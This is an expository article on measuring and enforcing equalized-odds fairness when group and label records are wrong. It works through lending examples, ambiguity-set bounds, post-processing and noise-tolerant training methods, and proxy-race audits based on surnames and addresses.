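# Distributionally robust equalized odds with noisy sensitive attributes and labels

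## Equalized odds, recording errors and ambiguity sets

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are rules or trained models that sort people into two classes, such as the loan applicants a bank accepts and those it rejects. The criterion requires equal error rates across groups. Among people who merit acceptance, every group should have the same acceptance rate, and the same should hold among people who do not merit it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gave the definition that later work uses.

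Checking equalized odds requires knowing each person's group, the decision made about them, and the outcome that the decision was supposed to track. The decision is usually on file. The group and outcome often come from a guess, an old form, or a measurement of something slightly different. An audit that treats them as correct can report a gap in error rates between groups that is too small, too large or in the wrong direction. Some researchers therefore calculate only how large the true gap could be, given a stated amount of error in the records.

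### Definitions

Let $\hat Y = 1$ mean that the classifier accepts a person. Let $Y$ be the true label, the outcome the audit is really about (1 for positive, 0 for negative), and let $A$ be the true group, which a sensitive attribute such as race or sex defines. Each group $a$ then has a true positive rate and a false positive rate:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_a = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a,\ Y = 1), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_a = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a,\ Y = 0).$$

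Equalized odds, as defined by Hardt and colleagues, requires the decision to be independent of the group given the true label. With two groups and two labels, this means $\mathrm{TPR}_1 = \mathrm{TPR}_0$ and $\mathrm{FPR}_1 = \mathrm{FPR}_0$. Their weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, it requires that people who will repay have the same chance of a loan in either group, but allows different chances for people who will default.

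Both criteria are appealing partly because a perfectly accurate classifier satisfies them. Demographic parity, an older criterion, requires equal acceptance rates across groups regardless of the label, so a perfect classifier fails it whenever positive labels are more common in one group than in the other.

Real classifiers rarely meet equalized odds exactly, and auditors measure the distance from it. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the two differences:

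$$\Delta = \max\{\,|\mathrm{TPR}_1 - \mathrm{TPR}_0|,\ |\mathrm{FPR}_1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0|\,\}.$$

With more than two groups, each difference is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's rate. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) and Fairlearn, an open-source software library for measuring fairness, both use this formula.

### A small example

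The later calculations use the same invented data set so that their results can be compared. It has 2,000 people, 500 in each combination of recorded group and recorded label. "Recorded" means as it appears in the data, which may be wrong.

| Recorded group | Recorded label | People | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| 0 | Positive | 500 | 350 | 0.70 |
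| 1 | Negative | 500 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 0 | Negative | 500 | 75 | 0.15 |

The recorded true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.70, and the recorded false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.15. The differences are 0.10 and 0.05, so the equalized-odds gap, the larger of the two, is 0.10. This is the point estimate, the gap an auditor gets by assuming the records are correct.

A recording error puts a person in the wrong row. If the group is wrong, the error distorts one rate in both groups. For example, if one accepted person in the top row really belongs to group 0, correcting the entry lowers group 1's true positive rate to 399/499 and raises group 0's to 351/501, while both false positive rates stay the same. If the label is wrong, the error distorts both rates in one group. If an accepted person in the bottom row should have had a positive label, correcting it raises group 0's true positive rate to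 351/501 and lowers its false positive rate to 74/499. Equalized odds conditions on both group and label, so either kind of error can affect it, whereas demographic parity doesn't use labels and is affected only by errors in the group.

### Where the errors come from

Many institutions have no reliable record of group membership. Tomar notes that they never collected it, people declined to give it, or the records contradict one another. The law sometimes prohibits collection. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) point out in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that US lenders cannot legally collect race and ethnicity for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Auditors then use a proxy, which is a recorded or predicted variable used in place of the unobserved one.

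Names and addresses are common proxies for race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, predicted the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters from first name, surname and home area. The predictions matched self-reported race for about 81% of voters, but the method classed roughly a third of self-reported Black voters as white. Race and gender can also be inferred from photographs. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of image generators, used a face classifier that was right about gender for 97% of test photographs and about race for 90%.

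Asking people directly is better but not infallible. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) notes that survey respondents may hide their group for fear of discrimination. Census data may also be a decade old when used. The US Census Bureau working paper *America's Churning Races* (2014) linked individuals' responses across two censuses and found that about 6%, or 9.8 million people, gave a different race or Hispanic origin in 2010 than in 2000. The linked sample was not representative, and a changed answer does not necessarily mean that either answer was wrong. Even so, an auditor using the older data would put some people in groups they no longer claim.

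Hospital records can be much less accurate. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, surveyed the families of 561 children and found that the hospital's record matched the family's answer for about three-quarters of the children. Registration staff sometimes assumed a child's race to avoid an awkward question. Many of the mismatches involved children with more than one racial or ethnic identity, which the record system was poorly designed to capture. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, compared parents' reports of race with the records of 4,333 participants and found that the rate of exact matches ranged from 41% to 78% across three health systems.

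Labels have a different source of error. Often the outcome of interest can't be observed, so the data record a related one instead. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their data show who was arrested again, which also depends on where and how the police work. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, show that even a small racial bias in this substitution can call an audit's findings into question. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) recounts a similar case in health care. A commercial algorithm for choosing patients for extra care predicted their costs instead of their health, and Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

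Sometimes part of the population has no label. For example, a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that if the auditor fills in the missing labels with predictions, the predictor's error enters the measured disparity, weighted by each group's rejection rate.

### Sampling error and recording error

Auditors already have a standard way to express doubt about a gap, the confidence interval. It deals with sampling error: the 2,000 people are a sample, and another 2,000 from the same population would have given somewhat different rates. For the true-positive-rate gap in the example, the standard error is

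$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{500} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{500}} \approx 0.027,$$

and the ordinary 95% interval is $0.10 \pm 1.96 \times 0.027$, or about 0.05 to 0.15. The same arithmetic for the false-positive-rate gap gives roughly 0.00 to 0.10. Since the equalized-odds gap is the larger of the two differences, a statement about it needs both intervals to hold at once, and *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) warns that two separate 95% intervals do not by themselves give a joint 95% guarantee.

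*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary sampling error can flip a verdict of fair or unfair. More data reduces this error. With 200,000 people and the same rates, the interval for the true-positive-rate gap would shrink to about 0.095 to 0.105. Hardt and colleagues argued that, with two groups and two labels, the few probabilities involved can be estimated very accurately from a sample, so they assumed that the joint distribution of decision, group and outcome was known.

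More data of the same kind do nothing about recording error. Suppose that in each of the two positive rows, 25 of the 500 people belong to the other group, and nobody knows which 25. Here are two ways it might have happened:

- All 25 people wrongly in group 1 were accepted, and all 25 wrongly in group 0 were rejected. Putting them right leaves 375 accepted out of 500 in each group, and the true-positive-rate gap is zero.
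- All 25 people wrongly in group 1 were rejected, and all 25 wrongly in group 0 were accepted. Now the correct counts are 425 and 325, the rates are 0.85 and 0.65, and the gap is 0.20.

The recorded table is identical in both cases. Intermediate patterns give intermediate gaps, so the records are compatible with any true gap from 0 to 0.20. If the data set were a hundred times as large and 5% of entries were still wrong, the confidence interval would narrow around 0.10, but the true gap could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.20. The narrow interval would then be misleading, because it would be a precise estimate of the gap between recorded groups, which is not the gap the audit is about.

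Xin and colleagues make the same separation algebraically for regressions on predicted race. Each estimated group effect is a mixture of the true effects of everyone the proxy placed in that group, plus sampling noise. A larger sample averages out the noise but does not change the mixture.

Statisticians call this situation partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the available kind would narrow the quantity only to a range. Kallus and colleagues proved that it usually arises when an auditor has decisions and outcomes in one data set, groups in another, and only proxies such as surname and postcode to connect them. Without unrealistically strong assumptions, the two data sets cannot determine the difference in true positive rates. They call a point estimate in this setting "fundamentally spurious" and recommend reporting the whole range, with confidence intervals around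 its ends to account for sampling error.

A range of possible gaps can still show which group has the higher true positive rate. If 10 people in each positive row had the wrong group, the true gap in the example would lie between 0.06 and 0.14, and group 1 would have the higher rate under every possible pattern of mistakes. With 25 wrong entries per row, the two rates could be equal, and with more than 25, group 0 could have the higher one. Better information, such as a more accurate proxy or a subsample in which somebody has checked the groups, narrows the range, as does an assumption about how the errors arise.

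### Ambiguity sets and the worst-case gap

Each way of correcting the records yields a different joint distribution of decision, group and label. The ambiguity set contains every distribution that the auditor considers compatible with the data. The term comes from distributionally robust optimization, which chooses a decision by its performance under the least favourable distribution in such a set. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

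Write $\mathcal U$ for the ambiguity set and $\Delta(Q)$ for the equalized-odds gap under a distribution $Q$. The worst-case gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{worst}} = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal U} \Delta(Q).$$

The supremum is the smallest number that no gap in the set exceeds. If a distribution in the set attains it, it is the maximum. In the example with 25 wrong entries per positive row, the worst-case gap is 0.20, twice the point estimate. The smallest equalized-odds gap in the set is 0.05 because the example does not change the negative rows, so the false positive rates still differ by 0.05.

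The worst-case gap is useful only if $\mathcal U$ is chosen well. If the true distribution lies outside $\mathcal U$, the true gap may exceed the worst-case gap. If $\mathcal U$ is very large, the bound becomes useless. For example, if an auditor allowed any regrouping of the people with positive labels, all the accepted ones could be in one group and all the rejected ones in the other, and the worst-case gap would be 1. The auditor's main judgement is therefore how wrong the records might plausibly be.

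A common ambiguity set is a ball around the recorded distribution, containing every distribution within a chosen distance, called the radius. At radius zero, the set contains only the recorded distribution, so the worst-case gap equals the point estimate. Most work on fairness uses one of two distances.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If 5% of the people in a row should not be there and others should take their place, the recorded and true distributions for that row differ by at most 0.05 in total variation. Acceptance is an event, so the row's acceptance rate can be off by at most 0.05. Errors of 0.05 in opposite directions in two rates can change a gap of 0.10 to 0 or 0.20, as in the example. Total variation ignores how similar people are, so swapping two nearly identical applicants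 counts as much as swapping two who have nothing in common.

Wasserstein distance takes account of how far probability moves. It assigns a penalty to moving probability from one value to another, and the distance is the smallest total penalty for turning one distribution into the other. In the simplest version, moving 10% of the probability one unit counts the same as moving 5% two units. An auditor can therefore assign a small penalty to a small misstatement of income and a large penalty to a large one, and can also set penalties for changes of group or label. If every change has a penalty of one, Wasserstein distance reduces to total variation.

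The right radius depends on which error the set is meant to cover. Kuhn and colleagues describe sets whose radius falls to zero as data accumulate, so that the robust problem becomes the ordinary one. That makes sense for sampling error but would be a mistake for recording error, because more data will not lower the rate of 25 misplaced people in every 500. The radius for recording error has to come from outside knowledge of how often the records are wrong.

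### Auditing a classifier and training one

In an audit, the classifier is fixed. Its decisions are known (400, 350, 100 and 75 acceptances in the example), but the groups and labels that belong with them are not. The auditor solves one problem, the supremum above, and reports the answer. Kallus and colleagues address only this task. They leave open whether a disparity should be corrected, which they think depends on the legal and ethical context.

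Training adds a second layer. The developer searches over classifiers, which differ in their parameters $\theta$, for one that predicts well and keeps its worst-case gap below a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \text{Loss}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{Q \in \mathcal U} \Delta(Q, \theta) \le \varepsilon.$$

Changing $\theta$ changes who gets accepted and which pattern of recording errors would do the most damage, so the inner problem must be solved again as the search proceeds. Wang and colleagues train classifiers this way against errors in the recorded group. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, cover both tasks for Wasserstein balls, auditing the worst-case gap and constraining it during training. Hardt and colleagues instead adjusted the decisions of a trained classifier until they satisfied equalized odds.

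Bad records can do more harm in training than in an audit because they shape the classifier itself. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) flipped positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group of several standard data sets. On COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, flipping a fifth of these labels made little difference, but flipping all of them lowered one type of classifier's balanced accuracy from 0.65 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* warns that an algorithm trained with predictions in place of missing outcomes may reduce the measured disparity by exploiting the predictor's mistakes, without changing the true disparity.

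Training against the worst case protects against this as far as the ambiguity set covers the errors, but it loses some accuracy. How much it loses is an empirical question. In the extreme case, a useless classifier that accepts everybody has true and false positive rates of 1 in every group, so its gap is zero under every distribution in any ambiguity set.

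## Equalized-odds correction with misrecorded groups

Hardt and colleagues make a trained classifier satisfy equalized odds by post-processing, which bases each new decision only on the old decision and the person's group. A misrecorded group can therefore cause errors both when an analyst works out the correction from data and when someone applies it to a new applicant.

### Four acceptance probabilities

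Let $p_{\hat y,a}$ be the final chance of acceptance for a member of group $a$ whose original decision was $\hat y$. With two possible decisions and two groups, there are four such numbers. Setting $p_{1,a}=1$ and $p_{0,a}=0$ leaves group $a$'s decisions as they were. A lower $p_{1,a}$ turns some acceptances into rejections at random, and a higher $p_{0,a}$ turns some rejections into acceptances. The group's new true positive rate is

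$$\mathrm{TPR}'_a = p_{1,a}\,\mathrm{TPR}_a + p_{0,a}\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}_a),$$

and the same formula with false positive rates gives the new false positive rate.

Hardt and colleagues choose the four probabilities that minimise the expected cost of wrong decisions while making both rates equal across groups. The cost and the constraints are linear in the four unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. A solution always exists, because accepting everybody satisfies the constraints.

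The problem can also be drawn on a plot with false positive rates on the horizontal axis and true positive rates on the vertical axis. The pairs of rates that post-processing can give one group fill a parallelogram. Its corners are (0, 0), (1, 1), the classifier's own pair of rates, and the pair it would have if all its decisions were reversed. The solution is the point with the lowest loss that lies in both groups' parallelograms.

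In the running example, assuming for now that the recorded groups are correct, group 1 starts at (0.20, 0.80) and group 0 at (0.15, 0.70). Neither point lies in the other group's parallelogram, so both groups have to move. If the two kinds of mistake are weighted equally, the best common point is about (0.177, 0.710). The program reaches it by keeping a random 88.7% of group 1's acceptances, rejecting the rest, and accepting 3.2% of the people in group 0 whom the classifier rejected. The share of wrong decisions rises from 21.3% to 23.4%.

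### How independent errors shrink the gap

Suppose some recorded groups are wrong but the labels are right, and consider only people with positive labels. Let $t_1$ and $t_0$ be the acceptance rates of the true groups, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ those of the recorded groups. Let $q_1$ be the share of recorded group 1 that truly belongs to group 0, and $q_0$ the share of recorded group 0 that truly belongs to group 1.

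The assumption that makes this tractable is conditional independence: given the true group and true label, the decision is independent of the recorded group. In other words, the classifier accepts misrecorded members of a group as often as correctly recorded members with the same label. Each recorded rate is then a plain mixture of the true ones:

$$r_1 = (1-q_1)\,t_1 + q_1 t_0, \qquad r_0 = q_0 t_1 + (1-q_0)\,t_0.$$

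Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the shrinkage formula:

$$r_1 - r_0 = (1 - q_0 - q_1)(t_1 - t_0).$$

Such errors mix the two groups, so the recorded gap understates the true one. The recorded gap still has the correct sign as long as $q_0+q_1$ is below 1. The same argument applies to negative labels, with their own values of $q_0$ and $q_1$.

With 5% of each recorded group misassigned at each label, the true-positive-rate gap in the example is $0.10/0.90 = 0.111$ and the false-positive-rate gap is $0.05/0.90 = 0.056$. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the two, 0.111. Without the independence assumption, the true-positive-rate gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20 at the same 5% error rate. Independence gives a single value because it determines how many of the misassigned people the classifier accepted, which is about 17 of the 25 wrongly in group 1 and about 20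 of the 25 wrongly in group 0.

It is easy to put the wrong error rate into the formula, because $q_0$ and $q_1$ are shares of the recorded groups, whereas validation studies often report the share of each true group with a wrong entry. The two can differ a lot when one group is small. Suppose group 1 makes up 10% of the people with positive labels, and 5% of each true group has a wrong entry. Recorded group 1 then contains 9.5% of these people correctly and 4.5% by mistake, so $q_1$ is 4.5/14, or about 0.32, and the recorded gap is about two-thirds of the true one.

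### Working out the correction from wrong groups

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, ask whether Hardt's correction still helps when some people's groups are recorded wrongly in the data used to solve the linear program. They assume that the groups are correct when the corrected classifier makes decisions. For example, an employer might work out the correction from crowdsourced guesses of people's groups and then ask each applicant directly.

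They prove that the correction never increases either gap if conditional independence holds and the errors are limited. At each label, the shares of wrong entries in group 0 and group 1 must add up to no more than 1, and neither share may equal 1. This limit is loose enough to allow records that are wrong for 45% of each group.

The mixture equations show why the result holds. The program equalises the corrected rates of the recorded groups, but each true group's original rate differs from its recorded rate by $q_a$ times the true gap. Carrying these differences through the correction leaves a true gap of

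$$|t_1 - t_0| \cdot \big|\,q_1(p_{1,1}-p_{0,1}) + q_0(p_{1,0}-p_{0,0})\,\big| \;\le\; (q_0+q_1)\,|t_1-t_0|.$$

In the example, the correction reduces the true gap from 0.111 to 0.010, just under the bound of 0.011.

That figure holds only if applicants' groups are recorded correctly at the decision stage. If new applicants' groups are misrecorded at the same 5% rate, with errors independent in the same way, the remaining gap is about 0.020, which is still a large improvement but exceeds the bound. Many organisations cannot use the group at that stage. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) lists the need for the group at that stage among the limitations that make post-processing less practical.

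Independence matters more than the number of errors. Awasthi and colleagues give a counterexample with equal numbers of people in each combination of group and label. The classifier accepts 65% of qualified people in group 0, 60% in group 1, and no unqualified people. The records wrongly place 15% of group 0's rejected qualified people in group 1, which is about 5% of group 0's qualified members, and contain no other errors. Moving these rejected people raises group 0's recorded acceptance rate among the qualified to 0.686 and lowers group 1's to 0.570, so the recorded gap is more than twice the true one. To equalize the recorded rates, the program cancels 17% of group 0's acceptances. Group 0's true rate falls to 0.54, which is 0.06 below group 1's, though it was 0.05 above before the correction.

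### Accuracy and experiments

Independent errors in the recorded groups often make the corrected classifier more accurate, because they make the original look fairer than it is and the program changes fewer decisions. In the running example, the corrected classifier gets 23.6% of decisions wrong if the correction uses the true groups and 23.4% if it uses the recorded ones. Awasthi and colleagues prove that wrong groups never raise the error rate in a balanced case like this one, provided the classifier accepts positives more often than negatives in each group. The error rate can rise in unbalanced cases. In one of their simulations, it rose from 0.400 to 0.407 when 5% of the groups were wrong.

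Their main test on real data used a drug-use survey of 1,885 people. One model predicted each person's gender from scores for neuroticism and agreeableness, and was wrong 40% of the time. Another predicted whether the person had used a given drug in the past decade, without using either score. The researchers corrected the second model with the predicted genders and, separately, with the true ones, and averaged the results over 200 random splits of the data. The table gives the results for four drugs.

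| Drug | Correction based on | True-positive-rate gap | False-positive-rate gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamines | No correction | 0.085 | 0.106 | 0.317 |
| Amphetamines | Guessed gender | 0.076 | 0.065 | 0.339 |
| Amphetamines | True gender | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.352 |
| Benzodiazepines | No correction | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.351 |
| Benzodiazepines | Guessed gender | 0.064 | 0.100 | 0.369 |
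| Benzodiazepines | True gender | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0.390 |
| LSD | No correction | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0.246 |
| LSD | Guessed gender | 0.095 | 0.059 | 0.264 |
| LSD | True gender | 0.061 | 0.032 | 0.279 |
| Cannabis | No correction | 0.092 | 0.052 | 0.214 |
| Cannabis | Guessed gender | 0.091 | 0.073 | 0.227 |
| Cannabis | True gender | 0.041 | 0.077 | 0.255 |

With 40% of the genders wrong, the bound guarantees a reduction of only about a fifth, and the observed improvements are mostly modest. For four of the 15 drugs, the true-positive-rate gap grew. Awasthi and colleagues attribute this to small samples, which is plausible, since for cannabis even correction with the true genders did not reduce the false-positive-rate gap. The gaps for crack, heroin and ketamine fell almost to zero, but these results are less impressive than they look, because the error rates were then about equal to the share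 of users, as they would be for a model that predicts nobody uses the drug.

They also altered the groups in two standard data sets: COMPAS, and Adult, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Random changes gave results close to the theoretical ones. When they changed groups only where the classifier had made a mistake, which violates independence, the gap on Adult grew sharply even at moderate error rates.

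### Adjusting the constraint during training

The shrinkage formula is also useful for training a new classifier. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, start from the same mixture equations. If the developer will tolerate a true gap of at most $\tau$, the recorded gap must be at most

$$\tau' = (1-q_0-q_1)\,\tau.$$

The method estimates the two error shares, uses them to shrink the tolerance (from 0.05 to 0.045 in the example), and passes the noisy data to any training algorithm that accepts a limit on the gap. Equalized odds needs one limit for each label. The classifiers do not use the group when making decisions, so wrongly recorded groups at that stage do not affect those decisions.

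Lamy and colleagues tested this on COMPAS after flipping 15% of the recorded races at random, as an agency might do to protect privacy before releasing data. Training on the flipped data with the original tolerance clearly violated the fairness limit. With the tightened tolerance, the true gap was close to the target, with a small loss of accuracy. An alternative that first tried to repair the individual race entries lost much more accuracy. These tests mainly used demographic parity, but the pattern was the same with equal opportunity. On Adult, with error rates approaching one half, even the tightened tolerance gave results far from those on clean data. The formula applies to the population distribution, and estimating the shrunken gap well from a sample takes more records as the noise grows.

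Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, keep the tolerance and rewrite the constraint instead. They assume that the developer knows a matrix $H$, whose entry $H_{ij}$ is the probability that the records put a member of group $i$ in group $j$. If $u$ lists the true number of accepted, qualified people in each group and $\hat u$ the recorded number, then on average $\hat u = H^{\top}u$. Inverting the matrix gives an estimate of the true counts:

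$$u \approx (H^{\top})^{-1}\hat u.$$

The method does the same for all qualified people, then divides each group's estimated acceptances by its estimated number of qualified people to get the true positive rate. With a 5% flip rate in the running example, the 400 and 350 recorded acceptances become 402.8 and 347.2, out of 500 qualified people in each group. The rates are 0.806 and 0.694, and the gap is again 0.111.

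For two groups this is the shrinkage formula in another form, but the matrix also handles three or more groups. It also works for criteria based on ratios, which Celis and colleagues prefer because a small difference in rates can be a large disparity. Rates of 0 and 0.04 differ by little, even though the first group has no chance. They prove that, with enough data, their classifier is very likely to come close to the required ratio and be at least as accurate as the best fair classifier. Higher flip rates and errors in $H$ both weaken this guarantee.

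In Celis and colleagues' tests on Adult, the recorded sex was wrong for 30% of one sex and 10% of the other. Without correction, the lower false positive rate was 0.45 times the higher one. Hardt's post-processing raised this ratio to 0.89 and the new method to 0.91, a difference well within the standard errors, and both reduced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.77. On demographic parity, the new method was more accurate than Lamy's at the same ratio of 0.85, with 0.76 against 0.67. But they measured fairness on test data with the same kind of errors, so all these ratios compare recorded groups and probably make every method look fairer than it is. With three racial groups in COMPAS, a strict constraint on false positive rates reduced accuracy from 0.67 to 0.53. Always predicting the negative class would have done about as well, since 47% of the training labels were positive.

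Broader comparisons have not identified a clear best method. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) tested 14 classifiers on four data sets while varying the errors in recorded sex. Four did consistently well, but only one of them was designed for noisy groups, and another used no group data. The study's fairness score averages the two signed differences in rates, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared methods on synthetic data generated with privacy protection. Equalized-odds post-processing was stable across privacy levels, although this kind of privacy noise also affects columns other than the group column.

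### When the guess and the classifier share information

All these adjustments require some form of independence, and whether it holds depends on the source of the recorded group. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern think independence is plausible when a lender guesses race from surnames and judges creditworthiness from income. It is much less plausible if the guess also uses the home address and the lender's classifier takes the neighbourhood into account.

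Suppose this happened in the running example, again with 25 people misplaced in each positive row. The people wrongly recorded in group 1 live in areas typical of group 1, which the classifier favours, so it accepted 22 of them. Those wrongly recorded in group 0 live in areas it disfavours, so it accepted only 12. With everyone in the right group, there are 390 acceptances in group 1 and 360 in group 0. The true gap is 0.06, smaller than the recorded 0.10, but the shrinkage formula increases the estimate to 0.111.

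Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, found this problem in real data. They trained seven models to predict gender on Adult, mostly from features the income classifier used, with accuracies of 83% to 84%. The true difference in true positive rates was 0.115, but the estimates ran from 0.103 to 0.205, and six of the seven were too large. Independent errors can enlarge a gap only through sampling error, so the six overestimates are evidence that the errors were not independent. An auditor who took the 0.205 estimate, assumed a 16% error rate in each recorded group and applied the formula would report a gap of about 0.30.

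A more accurate guess of people's groups does not necessarily give a more accurate estimate of the gap. The model with the largest overestimate was the third most accurate of the seven. The same researchers construct a case in which the true gap is zero but the most accurate possible guess gives an estimated gap of one. This happens only if, among qualified people, the guess puts everyone the classifier accepted in one group and everyone it rejected in the other.

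An auditor can check independence with a sample that contains the decision, label, recorded group and true group. Within each true group and label, the acceptance rate should be the same whether people's groups were recorded correctly or incorrectly. In the invented lending example, 88% of the qualified group 0 members recorded as group 1 were accepted, against 71% of the other qualified members of group 0. Without such a sample, the auditor can use wider bounds that don't assume independence, as in work on chest X-ray classifiers, or allow for arbitrary corruption of a limited share of the records.

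## Lending audits with race inferred from names and addresses

Methods that correct for misrecorded groups need a recorded group to start from, and US lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't have one. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes an exception to the legal ban on collecting race, which lets a lender invite applicants to state their race voluntarily if it uses the answer only to check compliance and the answer does not affect the application. Mortgage lenders do collect race under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, so researchers use mortgage records to test methods meant for other loans.

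The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census data to predict race from surname and home address. It starts with the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname, then updates it using where members of each race live. Suppose people with that surname are split evenly between group 0 and group 1, and members of group 1 are three times as likely as members of group 0 to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, so the applicant has a 75% chance of belonging to group 1. This calculation assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race.

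The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers. The case was controversial, partly because tests on data where race was known had found that BISG overstated disparities. Chen and colleagues set out to explain this overstatement.

### Assigning each applicant the likeliest race

Auditors have often converted BISG's probabilities into definite group assignments. They choose a threshold, such as 0.8, assign each applicant to any group whose probability exceeds it, and drop applicants who have no probability above it.

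Chen and colleagues use an invented town to show how an audit that infers group from neighbourhood can overstate a gap in loan approvals. The town has two neighbourhoods with 100 loan applicants each. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group 1 and 30 from group 0, and the low-income neighbourhood has 30 from group 1 and 70 from group 0. The lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the low-income one. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for group 1 and 30% for group 0, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood finds rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

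In a second version, the lender favours group 0 within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 in the high-income area, and 30% and 20% in the low-income area. Group 1 still has the higher approval rate overall, 55% against 45%, because more of its members live in the high-income area. The same auditor estimates 73% for group 1 and 27% for group 0, a gap of 46 points when the true gap is 10.

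The errors inflate the gap because they are related to the lending decision. The members of group 0 whom the auditor wrongly puts in group 1 all live in the high-income area, where most people get loans.

Chen and colleagues propose keeping the probabilities. An applicant with a 70% chance of belonging to group 1 counts as 0.7 of a person in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0. This weighted estimate gives exactly 40 points in the first version of the town. In the second it gives 18.4 points, which is still too high but much closer than 46. With unlimited data, its error in the approval rate of group $a$ is

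$$-\frac{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf 1\{A=a\},\,\hat Y \mid Z)\big]}{\Pr(A=a)},$$

where $Z$ stands for the proxies, such as surname and address, and $\mathbf 1\{A=a\}$ is 1 for members of group $a$ and 0 for everyone else. The covariance measures whether members of the group get more or fewer approvals than other people with the same proxy values. If they get the same, the error is zero. If the lender favours group 1 among neighbours, the weighted estimate understates group 1's advantage.

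The researchers tested both estimates on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public records omit surnames, so they used the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. Assigning each applicant a single race overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighted estimate understated them. The overstatement arose mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in tracts where their own group was concentrated.

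Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the overstatement, and the share of applicants left out rose from 6.5% to 63%. Differences in approval within tracts lowered the estimate, and differences between tracts raised it. These two errors happened to cancel more closely at 0.5, so the smaller overstatement there isn't a good argument for a low threshold.

### One proxy value, two data sets

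Chen and colleagues could measure these errors because mortgage records include race. For car loans, the lender's file has each applicant's surname, address, loan decision and, for loans it made, repayment. The census has race by surname and address. No identifier links a person's records across the two data sets.

Kallus and colleagues study what an auditor could learn from these two sources with unlimited data. The primary data set contains the decision $\hat Y$, the outcome $Y$ and the proxies $Z$, and the auxiliary data set contains the group $A$ and the same proxies. They assume that both data sets describe the same population and that the primary one contains the true outcome for everyone in it. The second assumption fails in lending because nobody observes whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

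Suppose a lender has 100 applicants with the same surname and address area. According to the census, 60 of them belong to group 1, and according to the lender's file, 70 got a loan. Only 40 applicants are outside group 1, so at least 30 of the 70 approvals must have gone to group 1. At most 60 could have, because group 1 has only 60 members. Group 1's approval rate is therefore between 50% and 100%.

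| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30 to 60 | 10 to 40 | 70 |
| Rejected | 0 to 30 | 0 to 30 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The ranges in the table are linked because, by the law of total probability, each row and column has to add up to its known total. Fixing one of the four inner numbers therefore fixes the other three. If 60 members of group 1 got loans, only 10 members of group 0 did, and the approval rates are 100% for group 1 and 25% for group 0. If 30 members of group 1 got loans, 40 members of group 0 did, and the rates are 50% and 100%. The gap among these applicants could be anywhere from 75 percentage points in favour of group 1 to 50 in favour of group 0.

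In general, if a share $p$ of the people with some proxy value belong to the group and a share $r$ have the decision, the share with both satisfies

$$\max\{0,\ p+r-1\}\ \le\ \text{share with both}\ \le\ \min\{p,\ r\}.$$

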